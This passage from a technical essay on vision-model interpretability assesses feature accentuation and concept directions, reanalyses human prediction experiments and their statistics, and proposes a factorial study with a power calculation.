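A more revealing direction, for towers, responded to churches and to old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but barely changed accuracy on churches, perhaps because the network can also recognise churches by features such as stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, which Flovik takes as a sign that the tower direction had been inhibiting that class. Top-activating photographs of towers would not have revealed the effect on chain saws, and an accentuated picture of a church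 probably would not have either.

### Trying a second dictionary or network

The last check is whether the result holds with a different dictionary or network. If a second dictionary for the same layer has a direction that matches the target, that direction's code should also rise in the accentuated image, which can be tested without new optimisation. Agreement suggests that the concept doesn't depend on one training run. But both dictionaries use the same activation vectors, so both codes can rise even if the image produced those vectors by an unnatural route.

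A direction's effect on the output may be more stable than the direction itself, at least when it is the main direction for a whole class in the layer just before the output. Flovik trained ten autoencoders on the same activations with different random seeds, and each learned a different set of directions. But as α increased, suppressing the main "church" direction reduced accuracy in nearly the same way for all ten.

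Changing the network made a larger difference. The classes that were hardest to suppress varied across ResNet-18 models that Flovik fine-tuned with different settings. In models trained on batches of 8 to 16 images, a moderate α was enough to suppress any class completely, while in those trained on batches of 64 to 128, only some classes could be suppressed completely.

A second network can help reveal an unnatural route, because a pattern that exploits the quirks of one network's weights is less likely to work on another. The researcher finds a direction in the second network that ranks photographs in a similar order, then checks whether accentuation also raises the image's score along that direction. Adversarial patterns sometimes transfer between networks, especially similar ones, so a rise in both scores is more convincing when the networks have different architectures or training data.

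If an accentuated image fails to raise the second model's score, the result is ambiguous unless the two models' directions already match well on photographs. The closest DINOv2 direction to CLIP's "Brazil" direction, for instance, responded most strongly to lamps. If an accentuated picture of Copacabana raised the CLIP score but not the DINOv2 score, that would probably be because DINOv2 has no Brazil concept, and the picture might still accurately reflect CLIP.

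## Testing whether people understand the model better

An accentuated picture can pass all of these checks even if viewers learn nothing from it. Researchers usually use a prediction test to measure what a viewer has learned. A participant studies an explanation of a neuron or direction, then sees two new images and says which one activates it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test doesn't require anyone to agree on a name for what the neuron or direction detects.

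According to *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), Judy Borowski and colleagues were the first to measure interpretability this way, in 2021. They tested neurons in InceptionV1 and found that a neuron's most activating photographs helped people more than pictures synthesised from noise. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues then asked participants to predict how an intervention, such as covering a patch of a photograph, would change a neuron's activation. The synthesised pictures helped, but not significantly more than photographs did.

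Photographs are therefore the standard that accentuated pictures have to beat.

### A harder test for accentuation

Hamblin and colleagues chose a task in which photographs might do badly. A neuron's top-activating example may excite it for a different reason than the image someone wants to explain. They built one trial for each of 50 randomly chosen neurons in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e:

1. Record the neuron's activations across the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set, 2.45 million activations in all.
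2. Take the crop with the highest activation as the dataset example.
3. Among the crops with the 1,000 highest activations, choose the one whose activation vector is least similar to the dataset example's. This is the target, the image to be explained.
4. Accentuate the target towards the neuron.
5. For the wrong answer, find the crop most similar to the target that leaves the neuron at zero.
6. For the right answer, find the crop that excites the neuron most while being about as similar to the target as the wrong answer is (within 0.05 in cosine).

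Because of the last two steps, participants have to work out which part of the target the neuron responded to. They can't succeed just by picking the image that looks more like the target.

Hamblin and colleagues recruited participants online and gave each group one kind of explanation or none. They report 298 participants after exclusions, but their group sizes add up to 293. The experiment took about five minutes, so a participant who answered all 50 questions spent about six seconds on each.

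| Explanation | Participants | Accuracy (%) | Printed standard error | Neurons for which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 50.3 | 5.05 | 17 |
| Dataset example | 97 | 55.9 | 5.04 | 14 |
| Accentuated image | 98 | 58.4 | 4.98 | 22 |

The last column adds up to 53, presumably because of ties. If all three conditions were equally good, each would be best for about 17 neurons, with a standard deviation of about 3.3, so 22 is not far above chance.

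Accentuation helped only slightly. Over 50 questions, it produced about four more correct answers than no explanation and just over one more than the dataset example. Assuming that participants either knew an answer or guessed, those who saw accentuated images knew about 17% of the answers, compared with 12% for those who saw dataset examples.

The dataset example was also a weak baseline, because participants saw only one and the target was chosen to be unlike it. In practice, a researcher would look at many top-activating examples, and some would probably resemble the target. The result supports using accentuation for unusual images, but it doesn't show that accentuation works better than a varied set of photographs.

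The experiment included no concept directions, and Hamblin and colleagues chose the neurons without regard to whether they were polysemantic.

#### What the p-value can refer to

*Feature Accentuation* gives one p-value, .021 from a two-sample t-test, for the claim that accentuation improved predictions on average across features. It doesn't name the condition that accentuation was compared with.

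The printed standard errors don't fit this p-value. The largest difference in the table is 8.1 points, between accentuation and no explanation. Its standard error would be √(5.05² + 4.98²) = 7.1 points, which gives t = 1.1 and a p-value of about .25. The p-value for accentuation against the dataset example would be about .7.

The standard errors themselves seem to answer a different question. They match the formula

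√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of participants. For the control group, √(0.503 × 0.497/98) is 0.0505, exactly the printed value. This is the uncertainty when each participant answers one question, so it describes the accuracy for a single neuron and not the average over 50.

The real test must have used a different measure of variation. A t-test needs a standard deviation, and one can work backwards to find the value that would produce p = .021 in each possible comparison:

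| Accentuation compared with | Unit of analysis | Difference (points) | Required standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset example | Participants | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| No explanation | Participants | 8.1 | 24 |
| Dataset example | Neurons | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| No explanation | Neurons | 8.1 | 17 |

Two of these standard deviations are implausible. With 50 questions each, guessing alone would give participants' scores a standard deviation of about 7 points, so 24 is far too high. The 5.3 across neurons is too low, because sampling error alone contributes about 5 points, so the neurons would have to be almost equally difficult.

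That leaves two readings of the test. If it compared accentuation with the dataset example across participants, new participants would probably also do better with accentuation on the same 50 trials, but we couldn't conclude that the advantage extends to other neurons. If it compared accentuation with no explanation across neurons, the benefit probably does extend to other neurons in the layer, but the difference between accentuation and the dataset example would have a p-value of about .5. The phrase "across features" fits the second reading better.

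Publishing the answers for each neuron and participant would resolve the question. A better analysis would also compare the conditions neuron by neuron, since all three groups answered questions about the same 50 neurons.

### Photographs of neurons and photographs of directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared neurons with concept directions rather than kinds of picture with each other. The first version of their study, *Local vs distributed representations*, describes three experiments on ResNet50. The researchers recruited 560 people and analysed 15,720 answers from the 393 who passed the attention checks and practice trials.

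They started from 80 neurons spread over 43 layers. For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used CRAFT, the NMF method described earlier, to find ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest in those photographs. This paired each neuron with one direction that accounted for much of what activated it.

Each participant answered 40 questions, either all about neurons or all about directions. For each question, the screen showed nine photographs on the right that strongly activated the neuron or direction, and nine on the left that barely activated it. The participant chose which of two further photographs shared the visual elements of those on the right.

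In the first experiment, people could sometimes answer without identifying the feature. For example, if the photographs on the left and one of the two choices all showed monkeys, a participant could rule out that choice without knowing what the photographs on the right had in common. The second experiment made this harder by choosing weakly activating photographs from the same ImageNet classes as the strongly activating ones, or from broader WordNet categories when there were too few. The third experiment kept this control but replaced four of the nine photographs on each side with MACO pictures synthesised from noise.

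Participants did significantly better with directions than with single neurons in all three experiments. Controlling for image categories didn't significantly change this advantage, although Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the control was only partly successful. Adding synthesised pictures lowered accuracy overall, most of all for neurons in the deepest layers. This doesn't show that such pictures are harmful in themselves, because each one replaced a photograph.

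#### How much depends on the chosen direction

Another test makes the advantage of directions less certain. Colin and colleagues also tried choosing the direction that was most often strongest across 2,900 photographs, instead of across the neuron's top 300. Participants who saw these directions did not do significantly better than those who saw neurons. Colin and colleagues used the top-300 rule for the main experiments after running the human test on both rules.

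The first rule is reasonable, since it picks the direction most relevant to the neuron. But the result applies only to directions chosen this way, not to dictionary entries in general. It also covers only one of the ten directions found for each neuron, and so only part of what excites the neuron.

#### What changed in the revised version

The 2024 abstract claims that directions are easier to interpret than single neurons, that this advantage grows in deeper layers, and that directions contribute more to the network's decisions. The revised version adds a second convolutional network, VGG16, and the evidence does not support all three claims equally well.

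The first claim remains the main finding, but the claim about depth has weaker statistical support than before. In 2024, Colin and colleagues found a significant interaction between depth and type of representation in every experiment. The revised version relies on separate correlations for neurons and directions. Even if one correlation is strong and the other is weak, showing that they differ requires a test of the difference itself.

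The third claim mostly no longer holds. Colin and colleagues now find no difference in importance for ResNet50 (p = .36) and only a slight one for VGG16.

The original comparison was hard to interpret. The researchers set a neuron or direction to zero and measured how far a class score fell, but removing a direction usually removes more activity, which could by itself explain a larger drop. The ten directions together approximate the layer's whole activation vector for the chosen images, so each accounts for a tenth of it on average, while one neuron in a layer of 2,048 usually accounts for much less.

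#### Recognising a pattern and understanding it

Colin and colleagues say their test measures visual coherence, meaning how easily people see what a set of images has in common. They describe this as a loose proxy for interpretability. Someone can put a photograph in the right group without knowing which property makes it belong there.

A participant who mistakes a detector of shadows under cars for a car detector, for example, will still choose correctly whenever the alternative is a dog. The trials in the accentuation experiment expose this mistake better because both answers are similar to the target. To choose correctly between a car with a shadow and one without, a participant would have to know that the detector responds to the shadow.

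Evidence from another network, AlexNet, also favours combinations of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that the principal components of AlexNet's activations are more interpretable than its neurons, and that explanations based on the components capture more of what the network does. *Network Dissection* found rotated neurons in AlexNet harder to interpret than the originals, but those rotations were random.

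### An automatic substitute for participants

Human experiments are expensive, and Zimmermann and colleagues spent about $12,000 on one of theirs. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, therefore developed an automatic score. Their interpretability index measures how similar the five photographs that most excite a neuron or direction are to one another:

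II(u) = (1/M) Σ sim(x_j, x_k), summed over all pairs of the top M = 5 images

The similarity can be based on average colour, shared class labels, or LPIPS, a measure that compares a trained network's activations for two images and weights the differences to match human judgements.

Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against people by using a simple program to answer the same questions that Zimmermann and colleagues had given their participants. The program chose whichever new image was most similar to any of the nine examples. They scored how well its choices matched the participants' choices, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect agreement. Agreement reached 0.71 for the early layers of ResNet50 but was worse in later layers. The index is therefore a rough substitute for human judgement, and only in early layers.

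The main comparison used an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Directions found by K-means had a higher average index than the layer's 256 neurons and than directions found by PCA, NMF or a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's directions also scored higher than the neurons. The number of clusters (128, 256 or 512) made little difference.

The top five images show only the extreme end of a direction's range, so Klindt and colleagues repeated the automatic prediction test with images that excited each neuron or direction less strongly. Accuracy fell for both but remained higher for directions. The difference was largest when the program compared colours and smallest when it compared class labels.

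They also tested directions between two K-means directions. The index dropped sharply between the two, so an arbitrary mixture of two good directions was usually not a good one.

But the gap between neurons and K-means directions was similar in an untrained network. Images with similar colours produce similar activations even when the weights are random, and K-means groups them together. A high index may therefore reflect the structure of the photographs rather than anything the network has learned. Training did change what the groups had in common. Colour predicted the groups best in the untrained network, and class labels became better predictors after training.

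The human data in this study covered only neurons. Klindt and colleagues applied the index to directions without asking people about them, so their comparison is less direct than Colin and colleagues'. The index also can't easily score an accentuated picture, because it compares the top photographs with one another, and these stay the same no matter how the direction is illustrated. The Autointerpretability Score described earlier has the same limitation when its descriptions come from photographs.

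### The missing experiment

The two human experiments cover three of the four combinations of target and picture:

| Target | Photographs | Accentuated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Hamblin and colleagues; Colin and colleagues | Hamblin and colleagues |
| Concept direction | Colin and colleagues | Not tested |

Adding the benefits from the two experiments would not give a reliable estimate for the missing combination, because the experiments used different networks, numbers of examples and kinds of wrong answer. The benefits may also overlap. Accentuation might help with a mixed neuron by bringing out the one concept that matters in a particular photograph, but a concept direction may already have only one meaning, leaving accentuation less to add.

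The missing experiment should therefore vary both factors at once. The following design is a proposal:

1. Choose mixed neurons in mixed4e by a fixed rule, and pair each with the concept direction that contributes most to it in the target photograph.
2. Use targets that strongly excite both members of the pair but don't resemble the top-activating examples of either.
3. Show every participant the unaltered target. Add either three top-activating crops or three accentuated versions of the target at different strengths.
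4. Ask which of two new crops excites the neuron or direction more.
5. Give each participant all four combinations, but never two questions about the same pair.

Showing the unaltered target in step 3 ensures that accentuation doesn't do better just because it shows people the photograph. Using three images in each condition gives the explanations equal space, but the dataset examples should show different scenes. The accentuated images for the neuron and the direction must be equally far from the target, as in the matched comparison proposed earlier.

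#### Making the questions equally hard

If a direction's right and wrong answers are further apart in score than a neuron's, the direction will seem easier to understand. Right answers should therefore come from the same percentile range for directions and neurons, and so should wrong answers. For example, each right answer could come from the top 0.1% of crops for its direction or neuron, and each wrong answer from the bottom half.

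The similarity rule from the accentuation experiment also needs changing. A neuron is one of hundreds of entries in the activation vector, so two crops can differ greatly in that neuron and still be almost equally similar to the target. A direction can account for a large part of the vector, and then a crop without the concept would have to match the target unusually well in every other respect to be as similar as a crop with it. This would make the direction questions harder. Measuring similarity with a separate image encoder would reduce the problem, and taking both answers from the same ImageNet class would limit guessing from categories.

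#### What each result would mean

The made-up accuracies below illustrate five possible results:

| Result | Neuron, photographs | Neuron, accentuated | Direction, photographs | Direction, accentuated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only directions help | 56% | 56% | 62% | 62% |
| Only accentuation helps | 56% | 62% | 56% | 62% |
| Both help separately | 56% | 60% | 60% | 64% |
| They help mainly together | 56% | 57% | 58% | 66% |
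| Either one is enough | 56% | 62% | 62% | 62% |

If only directions help, researchers can learn a dictionary and look at photographs without synthesising anything. If only accentuation helps, they can accentuate neurons without learning a dictionary. The fourth result, in which neither change achieves much alone, would be the best evidence for accentuating concept directions. The fifth would fit the argument that a seed image already selects one of a neuron's meanings.

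The fourth and fifth results differ from the others in their interaction, the benefit of accentuation for directions minus its benefit for neurons. In the fourth row, this is (66 − 58) − (57 − 56) = 7 points, and in the fifth it is (62 − 62) − (62 − 56) = −6. A suitable statistical model is

log-odds of a correct answer = α + β₁D + β₂A + β₃DA + participant effect + pair effect

where D is 1 for directions and 0 for neurons, and A is 1 for accentuated pictures and 0 for photographs. The coefficient β₃ measures the interaction. The model should also let the effects of D and A differ between pairs, because some neurons will benefit more than others.

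An 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly 3,100 answers in each of the four combinations, or about 250 participants answering 50 questions each. This is because the standard error of the interaction must be about 1.8 points, and with n answers per combination it is at most about 1/√n. Detecting an interaction of 2.5 points, the size of accentuation's lead over the dataset example, would take four times as many participants.

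Adding participants can't make up for testing too few neurons. If the true interaction varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 17 points, detecting an average interaction of 5 points would require about 90 pairs even with perfectly measured accuracies, so the original 50 neurons would not be enough.

Interpretability also depends on the network. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* reports that a version of DINOv2 adjusted to match human similarity judgements was significantly more interpretable than the ordinary DINOv2 or DINOv3. A result from InceptionV1 would therefore need to be repeated in a transformer before anyone relied on it there.

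#### A common question for neurons and directions

People could be more accurate on directions only because directions are easier to predict. A direction for cat faces is easier than a neuron that responds to cats and cars, even if the explanations are equally good. Both groups need to answer some of the same questions to test whether directions help people understand the same piece of the network.

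The paper could test this by asking participants which of two new images excites the neuron more. One group would first see images accentuated for the neuron, and the other would see images accentuated for the directions that contribute most to it. Some of the new images should excite the neuron through a concept absent from the accentuation target. For example, if the neuron responds to both cats and cars, a participant who saw only the cat direction would fail on cars, which would show how much of the neuron the explanation left out. Both groups should see the same number of accentuated images to keep the comparison fair.

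Another control would show some participants an accentuated picture made for an unrelated direction. If they did as well as those who saw the correct picture, the benefit would come from looking longer at the target or from the general effect of sharpening it. Participants should also rate their confidence and briefly describe what they think the neuron or direction detects. If accentuation raised confidence but not accuracy, the pictures would be persuasive without being informative. A second group who had seen none of the pictures could then try to predict new responses from the descriptions alone. If they succeeded, the first group had identified something they could put into words, rather than just matching images by their general look.
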